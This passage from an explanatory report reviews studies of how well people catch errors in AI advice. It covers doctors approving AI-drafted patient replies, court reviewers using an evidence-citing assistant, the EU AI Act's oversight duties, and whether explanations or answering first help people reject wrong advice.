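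When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. Willingness to report shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, though small studies with extreme results may have inflated it. In earlier experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, making targets rarer could raise the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

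A test with many planted errors will therefore tend to overstate both the catch rate and the false rejection rate in ordinary work, where errors are rare. The estimate of d′ should differ less between the test and ordinary work. Telling people after each case whether they were right teaches them how rare errors are, which may widen the gap between test and work. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave this feedback.

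These were mostly image searches, so the results may not apply exactly to reading advice. But a similar pattern appears when people label data. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. Combining several people's labels usually reduced both kinds of error. It failed in one condition where only 10% of images contained a target, because individuals there missed more than half of the targets, and a majority vote keeps any error that most people make.

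If planted errors make people more alert, one could also plant them in everyday work. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a version of this idea for mammograms, using students who searched for letters or fuzzy discs on a noisy background. In the usual arrangement, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person examined each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, raising the share with a target from 4% to 44%.

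The students knew about the added images. In the experiment with discs, which looked more like tumours, they found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and d′ was about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. They had hoped for a better result because two earlier studies, of airport security officers and of specialists who screen for cervical cancer, had found that short bursts of frequent targets improved d′. But the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

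The planted errors may also need to resemble the real ones. In an earlier experiment that Chen and Howe describe, frequently showing people one kind of tool helped them find a rare tool, but frequently showing them a water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. Doctors who often see planted dosing errors might therefore get better at catching wrong doses but not wrong diagnoses.

To compare two kinds of check, researchers can plant errors at the same high rate in both groups and see which group has the higher d′. To learn whether either check does more good than harm in practice, they need *k* and *r* at close to the natural error rate. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study added images to 2.9% of bags. At that rate, 80 errors per group would take about 2,800 cases per group, which is feasible for software that advises thousands of people a day but not for a small trial with volunteers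 acting as patients.

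## Reading and approving what an AI has written

The most common way to oversee AI advice is sign-off, in which a person reads an AI's output and approves, edits or rejects it. For example, a doctor reads an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message before sending it. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

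Organisations use sign-off as a correctness check, relying on the reviewer to stop wrong output. But the reviewer sees the AI's answer before working out their own, which makes people more likely to defer to it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports this effect in both doctors and laypeople. The procedure also doesn't require the reviewer to look beyond the output. In several experiments with planted errors, people let through at least half of the wrong output, though reviewers of court cases did better.

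### Why reading can feel like checking

Suppose an AI drafts this message to the patient with weak kidneys: "Your blood pressure is still too high. Please take 10 mg twice a day, with breakfast and dinner, and call us if you feel dizzy." A doctor can read it in ten seconds and find nothing wrong, because the sentences are clear, the schedule makes sense, and 10 mg is the usual dose. To find the error, the doctor has to check the patient's blood results.

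The doctor has done some checking by reading the draft, which would have exposed a contradiction or a dose that no patient should take. But the doctor has compared the draft only with itself and with what they remember. Someone who has understood and agreed with every sentence can easily feel that they have checked the whole message.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, suggest that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so don't feel the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. Their experiments didn't compare fluent answers with clumsy ones, so this remains a proposed explanation.

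The effort of checking may matter too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that a doctor can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Doing that for every suggestion would save little time, so doctors are strongly tempted to just read the suggestions. Sánchez also presents this as a hypothesis.

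### Faulty replies to patients

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area approved AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Each physician read 18 patient messages with drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and sent them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors, each requiring a different kind of check.

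| Error in the draft | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Reading closely, and knowing or looking up the name |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | The current guidance |
| No recognition that the symptoms could mean a blood clot | Rereading the patient's message and asking what could cause the symptoms |
| A child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as having a stomach bug | Rereading the parent's message in the same way |

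Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and on average they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. According to Medical Economics, 35% to 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least another 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly counted those drafts as carefully reviewed.

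Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. They had little reason to think otherwise, because they didn't know about the errors they had missed.

The blood clot and the child's diabetes were especially hard to catch by reading, because the problem was something the draft left out. Advice about stomach viruses can be accurate in every sentence and still be the wrong reply to this parent. Only five physicians caught that error. Sánchez describes a similar effect in a small study of ten breast-screening readers. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% working alone and 39% with the AI's prompts.

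The message study was small, and four errors are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a draft. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts. If they are rarer in practice, physicians may catch a smaller share of them. But physicians might also read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the answer.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in trial programmes at real clinics used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending them. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) also reports that errors and unnecessary details gave physicians more editing to do. But much of this editing may be trimming, and the number of edits doesn't show how many dangerous errors clinicians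 removed.

### Wrong suggestions in diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether AI errors mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included this training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions as well as their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

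Physicians given the partly wrong suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group given partly wrong suggestions and 90.5% of the time in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because both groups had good suggestions for the other three cases. If the whole gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the three faulty cases, physicians still got about 62% of those right, which would mean they often resisted the error or never saw it. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

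As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that training didn't prevent the problem but not whether training reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice in three cases, and physicians given the faulty suggestions might still have done better than physicians working alone.

A later trial gave physicians more help deciding when to be suspicious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the judgments of three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The rating could point to an error that the suggestion gave no sign of, but the trial can't show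 how much the rating contributed because the group received both kinds of help.

An experiment with nurses and physicians came closer to pure sign-off because participants only had to accept or reject each recommendation. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 68 people 21 short cases each, with 10 right recommendations and 11 wrong ones. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, although they learned after each case whether the AI had been correct.

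Participants also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They apparently sensed that something was wrong, but often not strongly enough to reject the advice. Because 59 of the 68 participants were nurses, who don't usually make diagnoses on their own, the result may be a poor guide to how well doctors would do. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which slightly raised both rejection rates.

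If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the formula in the previous section implies that a person with these rates does more good than harm only if the AI is wrong more than about 25% of the time.

Researchers had seen the same pattern in radiology. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

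### Eighty per cent or seventy-three

Shaw and Nave measured how often people follow wrong AI answers to puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone can check an answer by adding the two prices, if they think to do it.

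Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven such puzzles each. In most conditions they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People could think about each puzzle before consulting the chatbot, so they had more opportunity to form their own view than someone who receives a finished draft.

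The table covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. The first column of figures is 100% minus the catch rate, and the second is the false rejection rate.

| Experiment | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or pay for right answers | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| 2: no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% | 32.6% |
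| 3: no pay or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% |
| 3: pay and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% |

The widely repeated figure of 80% comes from the first experiment. The 73% figure (73.2% before rounding) comes from an analysis that pools all three experiments, including the people who received pay and feedback. In that analysis, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time. In the remaining 7.1% of cases, they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

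In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. They asked for its answer and followed it on about 42% of all the puzzles on which it would have been wrong. Neither of the figures above therefore means that people gave in to the chatbot on four out of five puzzles.

The chatbot's errors still did harm. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it.

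In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. Their catch rate was 42.3%, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also rejected fewer right answers, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others.

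The researchers tested pay and feedback only together, so it is unclear which helped. The combination also raised the share of puzzles people solved without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, so much of the improvement in catching errors may come from working harder on the puzzles. Even these participants solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, well below their score without it. Few workplaces could use this arrangement, because immediate feedback requires somebody to know the right answer already.

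People would probably catch errors better in many other tasks than they did in these experiments. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people were likely to think of themselves, so it often confirmed a person's first guess. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" but not a complete picture of how people use AI.

### Court cases with the evidence beside each answer

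Reviewers did better in a study of default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, which manually reviews up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year in debt cases. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

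This sign-off involves no AI, and many errors get through. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting first.

The researchers built an assistant that reads the case files and indicates whether each requirement is satisfied. For example, if the creditor must state when the debtor last made a payment, the assistant gives the date and quotes the sentence it comes from. The reviewer can open the original page with the quotation highlighted, then mark the requirement as satisfied or not.

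In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They used the assistant in half of the reviews. With it, they were about 5 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement. The table shows their accuracy on four of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
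|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they don't state an overall catch rate. If the students had approved every recommendation, their accuracy would have equalled the assistant's. The table shows that they were slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, which means they corrected more errors than they introduced. They were slightly less accurate on the seventh, which was whether the amounts matched.

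These differences are one to three percentage points, and the researchers did not find them statistically significant. But on the date of last payment, the assistant was wrong only 13% of the time, so the students' catch rate had to be more than 6.7 times their false rejection rate to improve on the assistant's accuracy. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the people with pay and feedback reached a ratio of 5.4.

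The assistant helped students find some kinds of defect much more than others. In 18 cases, the amount requested didn't match the complaint. Students found 61% of these mismatches when working alone and 94% with the assistant. But they found 68% of the 19 address defects when working alone and 63% with the assistant, a difference of one case.

### What helped the court reviewers

The law students had less experience than many of the doctors in the other studies, so expertise alone can't explain why they did better. The mammography experiment suggests that experience does help when people do the same task. But a doctor who knows a lot about childhood diabetes can still read a message about vomiting without thinking of diabetes.

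The students answered a list of separate yes-or-no questions using rules they had just studied. A list makes omissions easier to notice. A student who had to mark whether the files supported the debtor's address couldn't skip the question just because the assistant's summary read well. The physicians who read the draft about a stomach bug did not have to mark whether the child's symptoms could mean an emergency.

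Both groups had the list, so the study didn't test how much it helped, but there is a hint that it mattered. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Students working without the assistant rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. But they had more time than court staff and were readier to reject cases in general, including 18% of those without such a defect. Students with the assistant rejected 82% of the defective cases and 9% of the others.

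The evidence was also easy to find. It takes seconds to compare a date on the screen with a date on a highlighted page, but much longer to find that date in about 55 pages of files. The time savings were largest for requirements of this kind. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and the savings there were smaller and could have been due to chance. The physicians in Pakistan also had reference sources, but they had to decide which fact to look up.

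The errors also differed, because the assistant made its own mistakes, whereas Shaw and Nave chose errors that would appeal to people's intuition. A careful reader can find the gap left when an AI misses a page, but has no reason to look for an error when a wrong answer is tempting. The studies differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

The court's standard of correctness was also narrower. The students had to decide whether the files supported a claim, not whether it was true, so a wrong payment date would have passed if it appeared throughout a debt company's records.

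A clinic could use this design for the patient with weak kidneys. The screen could show the question "Is this dose right for the patient's kidney function?" beside the draft, along with the latest blood result and the dosing table. The doctor would then have a specific comparison to make. But the screen would help only with questions that somebody had thought to include, and the doctor could still tick the box without looking.

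### What the law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, so the rule would probably cover a European court using a tool like the one in Los Angeles. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do several things, as appropriate to the circumstances.

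| What the overseer must be able to do | What kind of demand it is |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Comprehension, though of the adviser and not of a particular piece of advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Comprehension |
| Monitor the system, so as to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance | Correctness |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | A warning about automation bias, which doesn't itself test the output |
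| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | The power to act once a correctness check has failed |
| Intervene or stop the system | The same power, over the whole system |

A physician who sends the stomach-bug draft could meet most of these demands. The physician knows that AI can be wrong, understands the draft, has heard of automation bias and is free to rewrite the reply, but didn't detect the error. Article 14 requires the system to support detection but sets no minimum share of errors that must be caught. A separate article requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The trial in Pakistan suggests that this may not be enough.

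The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with nurses' double checks of medicines, the rule's value depends on whether the second person works independently.

The Act as passed set these duties to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The start date for each system therefore depends on the current version of the Act.

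Liability may push people towards correctness checks sooner. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and that they give a reason other than that the AI made it. "Kidney function normal on Tuesday's blood test" would meet that standard, but "The AI recommended 10 mg" would not. A doctor who went to write the first reason for this patient would find that it wasn't true.

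## Explanations given with AI advice

A doctor who approves the message to the patient with weak kidneys sees the dose but not how the AI chose it. If the AI gave its reasons, the doctor might see where they are wrong. For example, if a note read "This assumes normal kidney function", any doctor who knew the patient would see the error.

But the system that chose the dose also writes the explanation. If it overlooked the patient's kidneys when choosing the dose, it may well overlook them again when explaining it. It might write, "The patient's blood pressure is still above target. This drug lowers it by relaxing the blood vessels, and two doses a day keep the effect steady." Every sentence of this is true, and the doctor who reads it understands the recommendation better, could explain it to a colleague, and has one more reason to believe it, but has no reason to think about the kidneys.

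Explaining more accurately how the AI works wouldn't necessarily help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects what the model actually computed (faithfulness), whether it makes sense to people (plausibility), and whether it helps them with their task (utility). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, which may give people unjustified confidence. It can also be faithful without being useful. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that even an accurate or faithful record of a model's reasoning may leave an error hard to find. For example, a faithful account of how an AI chose 10 mg might run to several pages without mentioning the blood test it never looked at.

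### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Because simply following a mostly accurate AI raises people's average score, experiments on explanations have to count right and wrong advice separately.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. Each person saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. The verdicts were right in 75% of cases, based on correct answers set by three car experts. Half the participants also saw a short explanation, such as one based on the car's condition and mileage.

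The researchers counted reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision was correct. By that measure, explanations raised the share of appropriate reliance from about 62% to 65%. The gain came from people following right advice more often. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no clear improvement under the stricter definition given earlier, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepted all the AI's advice would have been correct 75% of the time, more often than any group in the experiment.

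The table compares AI advice with and without written reasons in two studies, which show a similar pattern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well, and gave them GPT-4's verdicts, which were wrong in four cases out of 20. The false rejection rates for the second study are calculated from its other figures.

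| Task | Catch rate without reasons | Catch rate with reasons | False rejection rate without reasons | False rejection rate with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | 40.0% | 37.7% | 30.1% | 25.4% |
| Factual questions | 21.8% | 17.2% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Praise, judged by tutors | 34.0% | 25.0% | 21% | 16% |
| Praise, judged by others | 24.5% | 20.3% | 13% | 12% |

Both rates fell in every row, as would happen if people became less wary of the advice but not much better at telling whether it was right. On the factual questions, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial run.

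The explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When the AI's answer to a factual question was wrong, 65% of people who saw only the answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. In the study of praise, reading the reasons raised the average time per case from about 6 seconds to 11 but did not reliably improve accuracy.

Models that write out their reasoning step by step raise the same problem. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who saw this reasoning judged 64.5% of the answers to be right, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. The 41.9% depends on how often the AI erred as well as on how well people judged its answers, so it isn't a measure of how many wrong answers people caught. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when the explanation covered both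 the merits and the faults of the answer.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether people would catch more errors if they could see how the AI had reached its verdict. Some participants saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two agreed, people followed the AI more and caught only 25.0% of its errors, compared with 37.5% among those who saw just the overall verdict. The agreement looked like confirmation even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Seeing the two verdicts disagree made almost no difference.

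### An assistant that people could question

A written explanation may leave out what the reader wants to know, so another idea is to let people ask questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* with 306 people who decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first judged each applicant on their own. They could then change their decision after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

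One group saw only the AI's verdict. The others could also explore the reasons on a dashboard, in a chat with fixed questions, or in an open-ended conversation with an assistant based on GPT-4. They could ask which facts about the applicant had mattered most, what smallest change would reverse the verdict, or what the AI would decide if the applicant's income were higher.

The results below cover cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. (A second version of the fixed chat, which steered people back to their own reasons, gave similar results to the first.)

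| What people could use | Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% |
| Chat with fixed questions | 23% | 60% |
| Free conversation | 11% | 48% |

People who could talk freely with the assistant gave up a right answer almost nine times in ten. Overall accuracy was 62% to 67% in every group, with no reliable difference between groups. People who could talk freely took an average of 62 minutes to finish the study, and those who saw only the verdict took 22, though some of the extra time was probably spent waiting for replies.

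Each person saw only three wrong verdicts, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also added the free conversation after they had registered their plan for the rest of the study. Even so, the drop from 57% is too large to put down to chance. He and colleagues suspect the cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, the same overconfidence people show about how well they understand zips and can openers. They didn't measure it directly, but it fits with another result: the people with free conversation relied heavily on the AI, yet were worse than the other groups with explanations at picking out the facts that had most influenced its verdicts.

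The assistant's answers also had a limit that better conversation wouldn't remove. If someone asks why the AI approved a loan applicant, the assistant might answer that the main reason was a good credit history. That may be how the AI decided, but the person still doesn't know whether this applicant will repay, and asking more about the AI's reasoning wouldn't tell them.

### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

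Studies found disappointing results with explanations well before current chatbots. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) collected 29 comparisons from earlier research, many of them about predicting things like income, reoffending or apartment prices. They looked for cases where a person given an AI's advice and explanations did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. This did not happen in 21 of the comparisons. It did in three others, but there people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

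The other five were successes. Fok and Weld argue that in all five, the explanation let people check the answer itself, and they conclude that explanations help with a decision only as far as they allow this check. They sorted the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern is not much of a test of their conclusion.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI named an exit, usually correctly, and for some people it also drew the path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

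The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of accepting the answer unchecked. Suppose someone is willing to spend a minute making sure. If the maze takes 15 seconds to solve, they'll solve it themselves, and the drawn path adds little. If it takes ten minutes, they'll accept the AI's exit without checking, unless they can follow a drawn path in, say, 20 seconds. They won't check an explanation that takes three minutes to follow.

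The results mostly followed this reasoning. The drawn path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in the easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right, up" did not help. When each right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

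In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But software that can detect an illegal move could withhold the answer. The other versions also made errors easier to spot than they are in real life, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, which the explanation about relaxing the blood vessels lacks.

Worked solutions to maths problems are a more realistic case. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school-level problems, with an error planted in nine of the solutions. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a floor 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, made of six-inch tiles. A solution might correctly give the length of 20 tiles as 120 inches but then convert this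 to 12 feet. A student who knows that a foot is 12 inches can see that the length should be 10 feet.

Students who read the solution as ordinary text judged 73.5% of solutions correctly and found the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Those who saw the same steps as a diagram, with each quantity in its own colour, judged 85.6% correctly and found the faulty step 85.2% of the time. Finding the faulty step is the more informative measure, because a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions. It also had no group without an explanation, so it shows that the layout of the steps matters but not how much the steps themselves helped.

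These results are compatible with the ones on car prices and loans because the tasks differ. A student can check each step of an explanation against the question and the rules of arithmetic, but someone judging a loan application can't check the AI's prediction against the applicant's future, however clearly the AI explains it. Fok and Weld think most tasks that researchers have studied are like the loan task, in that the explanation doesn't let people check whether the AI is right.

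In some tasks, a person can use the AI's explanation to confirm a right answer but not to rule out a wrong one. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the route fails, but the exit may still be correct because another route might lead there. If the question were which exit is nearest, even a valid path to one exit wouldn't confirm the answer. The person would need to compare the shortest paths to all the exits.

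An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who notices that the reason is bad may reject the answer. Even if they don't reject it, they still have to solve the problem themselves, so the explanation saves them no time.

### What the reader can compare it with

People can sometimes spot an error from the AI's explanation alone, without checking another source. Kim and colleagues asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The AI wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People caught 30.3% of those errors, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent.

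About 70% of people accepted the answer even though the explanation contradicted it. The contradiction appeared only because the AI's figures were correct. If the AI had put the continent's population at 300 million, Brazil's share would have come to 71%, and the explanation would have supported the wrong answer. Readers would then have needed an outside source, such as an atlas, to find the error.

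For the patient with weak kidneys, an explanation that helps the doctor check the advice might read: "The dosing table gives 10 mg twice a day if the kidney filtration rate is 50 or above, and 5 mg twice a day if it is lower. This patient's rate is 82." The doctor opens the latest blood test, finds a rate of 38, and catches the error within a few seconds. Working out the dose from the beginning would take much longer. The earlier explanation, about blood pressure and blood vessels, could only help the doctor understand why somebody might prescribe the drug.

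Readers can also compare AI advice with their own knowledge. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that started with a right answer gave it up for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But they were less good at judging the explanations, because the features that made them trust an explanation were not the ones that predicted a right answer. When two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right one more than 10% of the time.

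A designer can therefore ask whether an explanation gives the reader something to compare with a source outside the AI, such as a blood test, the numbers in the question or the walls of the maze. The comparison also has to give a different result when the advice is wrong. The doctor could confirm in a textbook that the drug relaxes the blood vessels, but that would be true whatever dose the AI had recommended, so it would not help the doctor spot a wrong dose.

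Running the system on pairs of cases that need different answers, such as two patients who differ only in how well their kidneys work, can show whether an explanation helps people check the advice. If the AI recommends 10 mg for both patients, and a doctor with the explanation and the blood results still can't tell which patient is getting the wrong dose, the explanation isn't helping the doctor check the recommendation.

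## Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors who work out their own answer first can compare it with the AI's. For the patient with weak kidneys, a careful doctor might check the blood results and decide on 5 mg. If the AI then recommends 10 mg, the doctor has a reason to find out why the doses differ.

If the doctor's answer differs from the AI's, the difference is a sign that one of them may be wrong. Comparing the answers is a correctness check because the doctor's judgement doesn't come from the AI, but the check is only as reliable as that judgement. If the doctor also forgets to account for the patient's kidneys and settles on 10 mg, the answers match and the doctor may feel surer than before.

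People who see somebody else's answer first often leave its errors uncorrected, a weakness also found in nurses' double checks of medicines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms already marked by a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The four corrected just under half of the first reader's errors (213 of 446), including only 20 of the 52 missed cancers. The study had no group that judged the mammograms before seeing any marks, so it can't show how much the marks kept the radiologists from correcting errors.

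Researchers have tried three ways of getting the person's judgement first.

| Version | Before seeing the AI's answer | If the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, then revise | A person records an answer | The same person keeps the answer or changes it |
| Decide, then compare | A person records an answer | Software lists the differences, and the same person decides |
| Separate judgements | A person records an answer, and the AI answers without seeing it | A second person judges the case and breaks the tie |

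### Deciding, then revising

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (2025) reports an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. Those who received the AI's advice after an initial diagnosis were more accurate than those who had it from the start, and physicians without advice did worst. The physicians who diagnosed first also studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong.

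But people who have committed to an answer still sometimes give it up for a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 94 student and qualified radiographers. Each looked at X-rays from three patients and said whether anything was abnormal, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's yes-or-no answer. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 patients in the study.

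| Accuracy | Before any AI feedback | After the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| All participants, AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

The gain when the AI was right is statistically significant, but the losses when it was wrong could be due to chance. Many participants also looked at the X-rays on their phones. Because everyone answered before seeing the AI's verdict, the study can't show whether the losses would have been larger if they had seen it first.

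Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) did compare the two orders in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. For some pairs, people saw the AI's answer at once, while for others they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The AI was right about 92.5% of the pairs. The rates below are calculated from the researchers' breakdown of people's decisions.

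| | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 72% | 62% |
| False rejection rate | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

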